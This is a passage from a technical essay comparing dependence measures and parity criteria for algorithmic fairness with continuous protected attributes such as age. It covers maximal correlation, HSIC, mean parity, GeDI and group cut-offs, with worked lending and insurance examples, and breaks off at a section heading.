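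Calculating χ² requires the joint density of output and age, which nobody knows. Mary and colleagues estimate it by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed pair of output and age and adds the curves up. The result is smooth, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in the algorithm would change the penalty. Each estimate needs only a small batch of applicants, so the method can be used with deep neural networks, which are trained on one batch at a time. In their experiments, the penalty compared favourably with the best existing methods for binary attributes and could also protect continuous ones.

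Both shortcuts have drawbacks. Bell curves that are too wide hide real dependence, and curves that are too narrow make chance clusters look like dependence. Grari and colleagues consider the reliance on Gaussian bell curves a strong assumption that makes the method hard to generalise across datasets. Small batches are a problem because most fairness penalties, unlike prediction error, are not simple averages over people, so the average of many batch estimates can differ from the value for the whole dataset. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023) later designed a training method for f-divergences, a family of penalties that includes χ², and proved that the method converges even with small batches.

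### An adversarial network

Grari and colleagues went back to the definition and let neural networks search for the transformations f and g. Their 2019 preprint, *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019), had also tried a neural estimate of χ², but the published paper concentrates on the direct search. It uses three networks, and each round of training goes through the following steps:

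1. The predictor computes outputs for a batch of people.
2. One adversary network transforms the outputs and another transforms the attribute. The program rescales both results to mean 0 and variance 1 within the batch.
3. The average product of the two results estimates the maximal correlation. The adversaries adjust their weights to increase it.
4. The predictor adjusts its weights to reduce its squared error plus λ times that estimate.

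To test the estimate by itself, Grari and colleagues generated four artificial datasets of 500 pairs. In each, U was uniform between −10 and 10, and V was a non-linear function of U plus noise, chosen so that the ordinary correlation was 0. Without noise, the true maximal correlation is 1, and the neural estimate reached 1 on all four datasets. Kernel density estimation and the randomized dependence coefficient (RDC), which uses random non-linear transformations, gave lower values on the two most irregular functions. With noise, the neural estimate was again the highest, which Grari and colleagues take as a sign that it was closest to the truth. That inference is weak, because flexible networks can also raise the estimate by fitting the noise in a sample.

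Grari and colleagues next tested the algorithm on a fictional household insurer whose prices should not depend on the customer's age. Customers' ages followed a bell curve around 40. Floor area was largest for 40-year-olds and smaller for younger and older customers, so age and floor area had no linear correlation. The true cost depended on floor area and the age of the building. They trained the algorithm with increasing values of λ.

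| λ | Maximal correlation with age | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1,229 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 1,476 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1,861 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 1,938 |

The first reduction, from 0.62 to 0.27, raised the error by a fifth. At λ = 125, the error was 58% higher than at the start, and average prices barely varied with age, staying around 226 euros.

Grari and colleagues then compared four ways of training a network on real data: no penalty, their own penalty, that of Mary and colleagues, and a neural estimate of mutual information. The data were:

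- about 74,000 US census tracts, to predict child poverty independently of the percentage of women
- 36,311 French motor insurance records, to predict claim costs independently of the driver's age
- 1,994 records of violent crime rates, to be predicted independently of the share of one ethnic group in the population

They repeated each experiment five times, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Because every estimate of maximal correlation can be wrong, they also used a cruder check. They sorted the test data into 50 equal groups by the attribute, then averaged the absolute differences between each group's mean prediction and the overall mean.

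| Data | Penalty | Squared error | Maximal correlation (neural estimate) | Gap across 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.059 |
| | Grari and colleagues | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.008 |
| | Mary and colleagues | 0.541 | 0.075 | 0.019 |
| | Mutual information | 0.537 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| Motor | None | 0.945 | 0.201 | 0.008 |
| | Grari and colleagues | 0.971 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
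| | Mary and colleagues | 0.979 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| | Mutual information | 0.982 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| Crime | None | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.353 |
| | Grari and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.039 |
| | Mary and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.064 |
| | Mutual information | 0.782 | 0.395 | 0.136 |

The three penalties cut the neural estimate of maximal correlation by 46% to 73%, and the differences among them are small. On the census data, 0.057 and 0.058 are indistinguishable when repeated runs vary by 0.01 to 0.04. The neural estimate also favours the algorithm of Grari and colleagues, because they trained it to reduce that quantity. The gap across groups is a more neutral measure, but it compares only averages, so a small gap doesn't establish full independence. On the motor data, the gap was smallest for mutual information, although the paper's summary ranks Grari and colleagues' method first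 on all three datasets.

Even the best crime predictions kept a maximal correlation of 0.36, which is far from independence. Adversarial training also has a weakness in principle, because any two particular networks can only underestimate the maximal correlation, unless they overfit. A low value may just mean that other networks would detect a dependence these missed. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* makes this objection to adversarial methods in general. The χ² penalty avoids the problem in theory because it is an upper bound, but an estimate of it can still be too low.

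*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) showed that the same adversary can act on an internal representation instead of the final output. The argument about later decisions is strongest in this setting.

### HSIC, distance correlation and mutual information

Other indices avoid the search for transformations. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares pairs of people. If score and age are independent, two people of similar age should be no more alike in score than any other two. A function called a kernel measures the similarity. The most common is the Gaussian kernel,

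k(u, u′) = exp( −(u − u′)² / 2w² )

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width w. With a kernel k for one quantity, a kernel l for the other, and three people drawn independently,

HSIC(U, V) = E[k(U₁, U₂) l(V₁, V₂)] + E[k(U₁, U₂)] E[l(V₁, V₂)] − 2 E[k(U₁, U₂) l(V₁, V₃)]

For a sample of n people, the usual estimate is

tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

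where K and L are tables of the similarities between all pairs, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. There is nothing to optimise, which makes HSIC convenient as a penalty.

HSIC = 0 guarantees independence if the kernels are characteristic, as Gaussian kernels are. It does not with linear kernels, k(u, u′) = uu′, because HSIC for two scalar variables then reduces to their squared covariance, which is again 0 for the parabola.

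Distance correlation follows the same plan with distances in place of similarities:

dCov²(U, V) = E[|U₁ − U₂| |V₁ − V₂|] + E|U₁ − U₂| E|V₁ − V₂| − 2 E[|U₁ − U₂| |V₁ − V₃|]

dCor²(U, V) = dCov²(U, V) / √( dCov²(U, U) × dCov²(V, V) )

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and does not require a kernel width. If two quantities have finite averages, their distance correlation is 0 exactly when they are independent.

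Mutual information comes from information theory. For discrete quantities it is

I(U, V) = Σ P(u, v) log( P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v)) )

and for continuous ones an integral over densities replaces the sum. It says how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is 0 exactly under independence. It also limits the total variation between the joint law and the product law, which is at most √(I/2) when the logarithm is natural. In Example A that limit is 0.090 and the actual distance is 0.077.

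| Index | Value in Example A | Does 0 guarantee independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0 | No |
| Maximal correlation | 0.18 | Yes |
| Distance correlation | 0.085 | Yes, with finite averages |
| Mutual information | 0.016 | Yes |
| HSIC | Depends on the kernels | Yes, with characteristic kernels |

The values are not on a common scale, so 0.085 doesn't mean less unfairness than 0.18. They also can't share a single tolerance, unlike approval rates, which share the four-fifths rule.

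Current work uses all these ideas, mostly for groups. Monnier, George and colleagues, in *MIFair*, penalise mutual information between the output and combinations of attributes, such as the eight groups formed by race, sex and relationship status. They estimate it by counting, because neural estimates based on lower bounds can be too low and unstable. Counting requires enough people from every group in every batch, which is impossible when the attribute is an exact age. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares HSIC with two measures of the difference between distributions, the Kullback-Leibler and Cauchy-Schwarz divergences, using gender as the attribute. Its plots of how each penalty changes around a trained model suggest that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is the most robust.

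### From a small index to a small parity gap

A real algorithm ends up with an index that is small but not zero, and a lender may reasonably ask what a value of 0.05 permits. For maximal correlation the definition supplies an answer. Let C be any group of ages with a share q of the applicants, and let B be any set of outputs with overall probability p, such as all scores above some cut-off. Membership of C and of B are functions of age and output, so their correlation cannot exceed the maximal correlation. Rearranging gives

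|P(B | C) − P(B | not C)| ≤ HGR × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

This covers every grouping and every cut-off at once. If the lender approves half of its applicants and the maximal correlation is 0.05, the approval rates of any two halves of the applicants differ by at most 5 percentage points. A low index protects small groups much less well than large ones. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the limit rises to 25 points.

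Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, prove a bound of this type for HSIC. Their method splits a representation into a "fair space", which the classifier uses, and a "sensitive space", which collects information about the protected attribute and plays no part in predictions. An HSIC penalty pushes the two apart during training. For the resulting classifier,

gap ≤ c × B × √(K d) × √HSIC

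where K is the number of classes, d the number of dimensions in the fair space, and B the largest weight in the classifier's final layer. The constant c is at most √2 divided by the population share of the smallest group.

The theorem applies to any finite number of groups, but it limits only the gap between their average raw scores, before the classifier turns them into decisions, which falls short of full independence. The HSIC in the bound uses linear kernels, which detect only covariances, and the classifier's final layer must also be linear. In training, Shkabrii and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, for which an HSIC of zero would guarantee independence, but they report that a non-linear classifier can still recover the attribute from the fair space. A continuous attribute has no smallest group, so the bound gives no limit. Sorting people into 50 equal age bands would restore the limit,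 with a constant of up to 71.

In one experiment, near-parity held at one cut-off but not at others. On census data, with income above $50,000 as the outcome and sex as the attribute, FAIRSPLIT reduced the parity gap in decisions from 19.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The gap averaged only 2.4 points over all cut-offs, but at the worst cut-off it was still 19.8, compared with 36.6 without any fairness measure. Shkabrii and colleagues explain that the scores cluster in a narrow range, where small shifts create large gaps.

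### What a single number leaves out

One objection to dependence indices is that they hide who is affected. If a lender refuses the oldest 1% of applicants and approves half of everyone else at random, the maximal correlation between age and approval is only 0.10. In Example A it is 0.18, even though everyone has at least a 40% chance of a loan. Each index averages over the population, so excluding a few people entirely can count for less than moderately disadvantaging many.

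Supporters can answer that, besides a number, the calculation produces the best transformation f, which assigns a value to every age. For decisions, f is the curve of selection rates, and a plot of it would immediately show the excluded 1%. For scores, f and g together show which ages tend to go with which outputs. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* computes several pairs of functions, so weaker patterns can appear as well.

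Such plots are hard to rely on when f and g are neural networks, because two training runs can produce different functions. In *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning*, Giuliani (2025) criticises existing estimates as noisy, non-deterministic and hard to interpret. Giuliani instead restricts f and g to weighted combinations of functions that the user selects, such as age, age squared and age cubed. The same data then always give the same result, and the user can inspect the weights. However, a value of 0 no longer guarantees independence, because the dependence may take a form that the selected functions can't capture.

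The complaint that maximal correlation ignores the size of differences is harder to answer. If an insurer charges everyone in one group 500.00 euros and everyone in the other 500.01, the price reveals the group, so the maximal correlation is 1. Now suppose a second insurer's prices differ by 20 euros on average between two equally large groups, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 50 euros. The maximal correlation is then only about 0.20, so by this measure the one-cent difference is about five times as serious as the 20-euro one.

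This follows from Rényi's sixth requirement, that one-to-one transformations leave the measure unchanged. The requirement is sensible for a score to which someone will later apply a cut-off, because a cut-off between 500.00 and 500.01 would separate the groups perfectly, but it is a defect for a price that customers pay. Giuliani lists invariance to scale among the limitations of maximal correlation and proposes another indicator, GeDI, that extends the legal idea of disparate impact to continuous attributes. An insurer could also report the Wasserstein distance between the conditional distributions alongside the maximal correlation, because that distance is in euros.

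*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* argues that estimates of dependence based on bounds or neural approximations have no guarantee of accuracy, and so are not reliable enough to rank algorithms by their bias. Grari and colleagues' results on crime data support this. For the same predictions from their own method, the neural estimate of maximal correlation was 0.36, the RDC estimate 0.17 and the kernel density estimate 0.10. Mary and colleagues' method was fairer than the mutual information penalty by the neural estimate but less fair by the kernel density estimate, although the latter difference was well within the variation between runs.

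## Requiring only equal averages

Maximal correlation can treat a price difference of one cent between two groups as the worst possible violation of independence, although hardly anyone would call it discrimination. Some researchers conclude that full independence asks too much. In their view, an algorithm is unfair if its output is higher or lower on average for some people than for others, and the rest of the distribution does not matter. They require only mean parity:

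E[Ŷ | A = a] = E[Ŷ], for almost every a

In *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023), Wei, Li and colleagues describe the aim of mean parity as "equality on average" and give the wage gap as an example. Earlier papers measured the same idea under the names "mean difference", "mean distance" or "discrimination score". *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls independence "strong" and mean parity "weak" demographic fairness.

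### Why equal averages might be enough

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel argue for mean parity in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, using job advertising as an example. A website that recommends jobs should not steer some demographic profiles towards lower salaries. But groups may differ in how much they value flexible hours, remote work or a short commute. Full independence would require the whole distribution of recommended salaries to be the same in every group, which could make the recommendations less useful to everyone. Mean parity would require only the average to be the same, so one group could be shown jobs with a wider range of salaries than another.

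Full independence can also reduce accuracy more than mean parity does. In a simulation by the same researchers, the outcome depends on two inputs. The average of the first varies with the attribute. The second averages zero at every value of the attribute, but its spread varies. The best linear predictor uses both inputs and has a mean squared error of 0.03. Under mean parity, it must drop the first input, and the error rises to 1.01. Under full independence, it must drop both inputs and predict the same value for everyone, and the error rises to 6.01. A non-linear predictor could recover some of this loss, for example by using only the sign of the second input. The loss may be much smaller in real data, because the second input accounts for about five sixths of the variance in the outcome in this simulation.

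Mean parity is also easier to work with because averaging two scores that satisfy it always gives a score that satisfies it too, which is not true of independence. Suppose a lender averages two credit scores. The first is 40 or 60 with equal probability at every age. The second equals the first for the younger half of applicants, but for the older half it is 60 when the first is 40, and 40 when the first is 60. Each score is independent of age, but their average is 40 or 60 for younger applicants and always 50 for older ones. A cut-off of 55 therefore approves half of the younger applicants and none of the older ones. The averaged score still satisfies mean parity, since its mean is 50 in both halves.

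This property let Wei and colleagues write down an explicit formula for the most accurate predictor with mean parity, within a family of predictors built from kernels. They also found that halving every group's gap adds only a quarter of the error that closing it would add. Other researchers use equal averages only as a substitute for the criterion they want. In *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Donini and Pontil want equal distributions among people with similar outcomes, but they match averages during training because that problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall.

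### Decisions and scores

For yes-or-no decisions, mean parity is the same condition as independence, because the average output at a given age is the approval rate, which determines the decision's whole distribution at that age. Wei and colleagues state this for two groups, but the reasoning works for any attribute.

Equal averages don't guarantee independence once there are three possible outputs. A lender could offer 10,000 euros to everyone under 40, 20,000 to half of the older applicants, and nothing to the other half. The average offer is the same at every age, but the offers depend on age.

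For scores, independence still implies mean parity, but not the other way round. Wei and colleagues prove that a difference between averages never exceeds the corresponding Wasserstein distance W₁. If U follows one law and V the other, then however one pairs their values,

|E[U] − E[V]| = |E[U − V]| ≤ E|U − V|

and W₁ is the smallest possible value of the right-hand side. Between the youngest and the oldest applicants in Example B, the averages differ by 12 points and W₁ is 12.1. If the lender removes the difference between the averages, W₁ is still 4.8.

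Mean parity is nevertheless much stronger than zero correlation. Let m(a) = E[Ŷ | A = a] be the average output at age a. For any function g of the attribute, Cov(Ŷ, g(A)) = Cov(m(A), g(A)). This covariance is 0 for every g if m is constant, and positive for g = m if m varies, so mean parity holds exactly when the output is uncorrelated with every function of the attribute. (A maximal correlation of 0 requires this for every function of the output as well.) The zero correlation between decisions and age in Example A therefore does not show that the lender satisfies mean parity. Mean parity also removes the need to choose age groups. Because g can indicate membership of any age group, the average output must be the same inside each group as outside it.

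### Measuring the difference in averages

*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* proposes the average distance between the local average m(A) and the overall average:

GDP = E|m(A) − E[Ŷ]|

The name "generalized demographic parity" (GDP) is misleading for scores, because a GDP of 0 guarantees only mean parity for them. For any yes-or-no decision, GDP equals the total variation distance between the joint law and the product law. In Example A, both are 0.077.

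For two groups, GDP is the ordinary gap multiplied by a factor that depends on their sizes. Let p be the share of applicants in group b, and let m_a and m_b be the average outputs of the two groups. The overall average is (1 − p)m_a + p m_b, so

m_a − E[Ŷ] = p(m_a − m_b)

m_b − E[Ŷ] = −(1 − p)(m_a − m_b)

Taking absolute values and weighting each by its group's share gives

GDP = (1 − p) × p|m_a − m_b| + p × (1 − p)|m_a − m_b| = 2p(1 − p)|m_a − m_b|

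The lender that approves 50% of group a and 25% of group b has p = 1/3 and a GDP of 0.11. If group b made up 1% of the applicants, the same approval rates would give a GDP of 0.005. A small group can therefore fare very badly with little effect on the GDP, and a tolerance that suits one population may be far too loose for another.

Petrulionyte and colleagues use the variance of the local averages instead:

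DPVar = Var(m(A))

In Example A, DPVar is 0.008. Squaring gives large deviations more weight, so the square root of DPVar (here 0.089) is never smaller than GDP. Dividing DPVar by the variance of the output gives a Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that the attribute accounts for. For decisions, this index is the square of the maximal correlation. Bénesse and colleagues express statistical parity as a Sobol index of 0.

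A Sobol index includes indirect influence. If a score depends only on income, and income rises with age, the index for age is positive even though the algorithm never uses age. Bénesse and colleagues also describe a version that leaves out these effects, which would be 0 here. A criterion meant to detect proxies must use the ordinary version.

The third index is Generalized Disparate Impact, or GeDI. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, let the user decide which patterns count as unfair. The user chooses functions f₁ to f_k of the attribute, such as powers of age, and fits the output to them by least squares:

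Ŷ ≈ c₀ + c₁f₁(A) + … + c_k f_k(A)

GeDI is then |c₁| + … + |c_k|. If the only function is the attribute itself, GeDI is the absolute slope of the regression line, |Cov(A, Ŷ) / Var(A)|. For two groups coded 0 and 1, this is the gap between the groups' average Ŷ.

The linear version is 0 in Example A because the regression line is flat. Adding the square of age captures the dip in the middle. The selection rate is then 0.7 − 1.2a + 1.2a², so GeDI is 2.4. This value depends on where the age scale starts. If the median age is set to 0 instead of 0.5, the same selection rate is written as 0.4 + 1.2a², and GeDI is 1.2. Whether GeDI is 0 does not depend on where the scale starts, so with several powers of age, GeDI is more useful for detecting a pattern than for measuring its size.

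| Index | Lender with two groups | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.11 | 0.077 | 3 |
| DPVar | 0.014 | 0.008 | 12 |
| Sobol index | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.15 |
| Linear GeDI | 0.25 | 0 | 12 |

GDP, DPVar and GeDI all depend on the size of a difference, unlike maximal correlation. With two equally large groups, a one-cent difference in price gives a GDP of 0.005 euros, and an average difference of 20 euros gives a GDP of 10 euros. The Sobol index lacks this advantage. It is 1 for the one-cent difference, because the group explains all the variance in price.

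### Experiments with GDP

*Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* uses GDP as a training penalty. To estimate the average output at a given age, the method takes a weighted average over everyone in the data and gives more weight to people of similar age. The experiments used:

- records of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census (the Adult dataset), to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, with age as the attribute
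- 1,994 US communities (Crimes), to predict violent crime, with the share of Black residents as the attribute
- two samples of 66,569 and 67,797 users of the Slovak social network Pokec, to predict their field of work, with age as the attribute

On Adult, when GDP was below 0.02, the method was over 1% more accurate than the other methods tested, which included an adversarial network and the χ² penalty of Mary and colleagues. On Crimes, its mean absolute error was more than 2% lower. On Pokec, with three types of neural network, it cut GDP by at least 80% and lost 2% in accuracy, while the other methods lost more. The other methods also did worse when they split the attribute into two groups than when they used its exact value.

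These comparisons favour the new method because they measure fairness by GDP, which only the new method and a cruder version of it were trained to reduce. The χ² penalty is meant to achieve full independence, and nobody checked how close each method came to that. On Adult and Pokec, GDP is also defined on predicted probabilities, not the final yes-or-no predictions, so a low GDP does not guarantee equal rates of positive predictions.

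The paper also connects GDP to adversarial training. Its adversary guesses the attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores 1 minus its absolute error. The paper proves that the best adversary's average score is at least as high as GDP. This result is not very informative, because even an adversary that always guesses 0.5 satisfies it. That adversary scores at least 0.5, and GDP cannot exceed 0.5 when outputs lie between 0 and 1, however unfair the predictor is.

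### GeDI on training data and new data

Giuliani and colleagues tested whether a limit on GeDI still holds outside the training data. They used Adult and the crime data (Communities & Crime), each with a two-group attribute and a continuous one. The limit was 20% of the linear GeDI in the original data. For continuous attributes, they applied it to a GeDI with powers of the attribute up to the fifth. The table gives averages over five splits of the data for one of their training methods, with GeDI shown relative to the original data, so the target is 0.20. The last column gives predictive quality on new data without and with the limit, measured by accuracy for Adult and by R², the share of variance explained, for the crime data.

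| Data and attribute | Model | GeDI, training data | GeDI, new data | Predictive quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Random forest | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.85 → 0.84 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| | Neural network | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
| Crime, race (two groups) | Random forest | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.63 → 0.52 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.63 → 0.54 |
| | Neural network | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.58 → 0.49 |
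| Adult, age | Random forest | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 → 0.83 |
| | Neural network | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.78 |
| Crime, share of Black residents | Random forest | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.46 |
| | Gradient boosting | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| | Neural network | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.58 → 0.40 |

With two groups, the limit held fairly well on new data, except for the random forest on Adult. It did not hold with continuous attributes, where GeDI on new data was between 0.57 and 0.92, although most models had come close to 0.20 in training. The limit still reduced GeDI on new data by 49% to 85% compared with the same models without it.

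Giuliani and colleagues suggest that the limit was too demanding because models without it add to the discrimination already in the data. On Adult, these models had GeDI values of 3.4 to 4.1 in training. But the random forest had a GeDI of 3.4 even though it reproduced almost every training label and so can't have added much discrimination. A likelier explanation is that the index with five powers of age is larger than the linear one used for comparison.

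### Two-level training

DPVar is hard to use as a penalty because the local averages change whenever the predictor changes. Petrulionyte and colleagues handle this in their July 2026 paper by training two neural networks in turn:

1. A helper network learns to predict the predictor's current outputs from the attribute alone, using one part of the training data. The function with the smallest squared error is the conditional average, so the helper approximates m.
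2. The predictor adjusts its weights to reduce its squared error plus α times DPVar, with the helper's values in place of m. It does this on a different part of the data, apart from one term of the formula below, and then the cycle starts again.

The adjustment in step 2 has to allow for the fact that a new predictor will have new local averages. The researchers show that the penalty's gradient, which tells the program how to change the weights, has a simple form:

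2α E[(m(A) − E[Ŷ]) × ∂Ŷ]

Here ∂Ŷ is the effect of a small change in the weights on a person's output. So the penalty lowers outputs for people whose local average is too high and raises them for people whose local average is too low, in proportion to the gap. Functional bilevel optimization (FBO) uses this formula directly. The alternative, iterative differentiation (ITD), tracks how the helper would change over several further training steps.

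In the two-input simulation, FBO came close to the best possible trade-off between error and DPVar over almost the whole range. For harder tests, the researchers chose 21 of 105 public regression tasks in which fairness and accuracy conflicted. These datasets had no natural protected attribute, so they used between 3 and 20 numerical columns that were correlated with both the outcome and the remaining columns instead. They ran every method on 11 random splits of each dataset and counted how often each had the lowest error within a given limit on DPVar. ITD won most often under strict, medium and loose limits. FBO came second under the strict and loose limits, but a version of the GDP penalty narrowly beat it under the medium one.

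The last experiment used a real attribute with ten dimensions. For each community in the crime data, it consisted of four racial or ethnic shares, four age shares, the share of foreign-born residents and the share with limited English. The GDP penalty would need an impossibly large grid in ten dimensions, so it used a version of the attribute compressed to two. With DPVar weighted twice as heavily as squared error, FBO had a lower error than the GDP penalty (by 0.020) and a lower DPVar (by 0.062), and its weighted total was lower in all five splits. With DPVar weighted ten times as heavily, FBO's total was lower in four splits, but ITD's was higher in all five. With so few splits, even a difference in the same direction in all five is not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

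An HSIC penalty with linear kernels, a much simpler method than FBO, did about as well on these data over most of the range. It trained in 0.6 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for FBO. But linear kernels detect only covariances, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much requiring full independence would have reduced accuracy.

### Same average, different approval rates

As the adjusted scores in Example B showed, mean parity does not guarantee equal approval rates once a lender applies a cut-off. Which ages lose out depends on the cut-off. Suppose the adjusted scores average 56 at every age, with the standard deviation still at 5 + 6a. GDP, DPVar and GeDI are all 0, but the approval rates are as follows:

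| Cut-off | Youngest (a = 0) | Median age (a = 0.5) | Oldest (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 97.7% | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| 56 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 66 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 18.2% |

A strict lender favours the oldest applicants and a lenient one the youngest. Between these two ages, the gap is widest at a cut-off of about 63, where it reaches 18 percentage points. Mean parity allows this because a difference between averages is the sum of the gaps at all cut-offs, and positive and negative gaps cancel:

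E[Ŷ | A = a] − E[Ŷ | A = b] = ∫ ( P(Ŷ > t | A = a) − P(Ŷ > t | A = b) ) dt

But a lender uses only one cut-off at a time. If it refuses a young applicant at a cut-off of 66, that applicant does not benefit from the fact that a cut-off of 46 would have favoured the young.

*Retiring ΔDP* (2023) raises the same objection to measuring statistical parity by the gap between two groups' averages. It recommends the area between their density curves, which is twice the total variation distance, or the area between their cumulative distribution curves, which is W₁. *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (2021) uses the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves at any cut-off. For continuous attributes, Bénesse and colleagues describe a Cramér–von Mises index, which measures how much the share of people below a cut-off varies with the attribute, averaged over all cut-offs. Each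 measure is 0 only under full independence.

Giuliani and colleagues reply that the spread of outputs can differ because of a third variable that is correlated with the attribute but raises no ethical concern. For example, older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, so an algorithm can more easily separate good risks from bad ones among them. Young applicants all get scores close to the average because the lender knows little about them.

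That does not help a young applicant who would repay. Suppose true creditworthiness has the same distribution at every age, with an average of 56 and a standard deviation of 11, and only the lender's information differs. Then 18% of the youngest applicants deserve a score above 66, but only 2% get one. The same reply would also excuse differences in averages. If members of one group prefer short commutes, and jobs with short commutes pay less, their average recommended salary will be lower for an equally innocent reason. Mean parity forbids this difference, so its supporters need to explain why an innocent cause excuses a difference in spread but not a difference in averages.

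Mean parity is easier to defend when nobody applies a cut-off. If the output is an insurance premium, equal averages mean that the insurer collects the same amount per customer at every age. But unlike independence, mean parity can be lost when the output is converted to a different scale. Suppose an algorithm predicts the logarithm of salary, and the predictions are normal with the same average in two groups but standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. After conversion to euros, the average predicted salary is 17% higher in the second group.

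Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, agree that full independence is often too strict for scores, but they want parity at the points people use in practice. For example, pay-transparency rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom require employers to report medians and quartiles, and lending audits compare approval rates at the current cut-off. Under the paper's criterion, the user picks a few thresholds, and the same share of every group must score below each one. A single threshold gives parity for one decision, and adding more brings the criterion closer to full independence.

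Their method starts from an ordinary predictor and assigns a penalty, positive or negative, to scoring below each threshold in each group. Each person then receives the score that minimises the squared change from the original prediction, weighted by the size of the group, plus any penalties. The method therefore moves people across a threshold only if they were already close to it. With a cut-off of 66, the lender would raise some young applicants from just below the cut-off to just above it, move some older ones the other way, and leave scores around 50 unchanged. If it later changed the cut-off to 60, the guarantee would no longer apply. The method also requires a finite number of groups, so the lender would first have to divide its applicants into age groups.

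## Cutting a continuous attribute into groups

Some researchers prefer groups to any single index even when the attribute is continuous. They cut age into bands, such as under 30, 30 to 50 and over 50, and compare selection rates across the bands as they would for men and women. Under this approach, selection is fair if the rates are equal.

### The case for groups

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, prefer groups because indices such as maximal correlation and GeDI don't show who is worse off. In Example A, approval rates for a few age bands would show that the lender disfavours the middle-aged. A plot of the approval rate against age would show this too, so the objection applies mainly to publishing an index by itself.

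Groups can also make a remedy easier to explain. In *Long-Term Fairness Strategies in Ranking with Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, Giuliani, Misino and colleagues ranked school students in the Canary Islands by their mathematics scores to find those at risk of dropping out. The protected attribute was a continuous index of economic, social and cultural status. One version of the method cut the index into four levels and reduced the scores at each level by a fixed percentage. The other adjusted scores along a smooth curve. The researchers consider both legitimate, because some users will need the simpler rule. Both versions measured unfairness with GeDI on the uncut index, so the cuts affected only the remedy.

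The strongest practical reason to cut a continuous attribute into groups is that courts, regulators and auditors compare groups. An employer accused of discrimination will have to answer a claim about selection rates, whatever the maximal correlation between its decisions and the attribute.

Bian and You (2025), however, warn in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that reducing an attribute with many values to two values may misstate the level of discrimination. Example A shows how large the error can be.

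### One lender, different verdicts

The four-fifths rule of US employment regulation treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It does not officially apply to loans or age, but it is a convenient benchmark. The table applies it to the lender in Example A, which approves 70% of the youngest and oldest applicants and 40% of those in the middle.

| Age groups | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
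|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 | Pass |
| Youngest quarter and the rest | 47.5% | 57.5% | 0.83 | Pass |
| Three equal groups | 41.1% | 54.4% | 0.76 | Fail |
| Four equal groups | 42.5% | 57.5% | 0.74 | Fail |
| Ten equal groups | 40.4% | 64.4% | 0.63 | Fail |
| Every exact age | 40.0% | 70.0% | 0.57 | Fail |

With four equal groups, the approval rates from youngest to oldest are 0.575, 0.425, 0.425 and 0.575. With a single cut at the midpoint, each half combines one high-rate group with one low-rate group, so both halves have an approval rate of 0.5.

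Splitting a group can never raise the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest. The group's approval rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part has a rate as high as the whole group's, and at least one has a rate as low. The highest rate therefore stays the same or rises, and the lowest stays the same or falls. A lender that passes with ten groups will also pass if it merges some of them, but passing with the merged groups doesn't guarantee passing with the original ten.

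This gives a lender an easy way to flatter its system. If it makes a single cut at age rank c, the approval rate of the younger group minus that of the older group is

0.2 × (1 − 2c)

Any cut between about the 21st and the 79th percentile of age passes the four-fifths rule. The lender could try several cuts, report one that passes, and truthfully state that it had compared younger and older applicants. A critic could likewise choose a cut at the 10th percentile, where the ratio is 0.75 and the lender fails.

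Fixing the cuts before anyone sees the results would prevent both tricks, though it would not make the cuts informative. Narrow bands hide less, but they contain fewer people and produce more false alarms. False alarms are already a problem with ordinary groups. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) showed that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying populations did not differ.

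### Either side of a boundary

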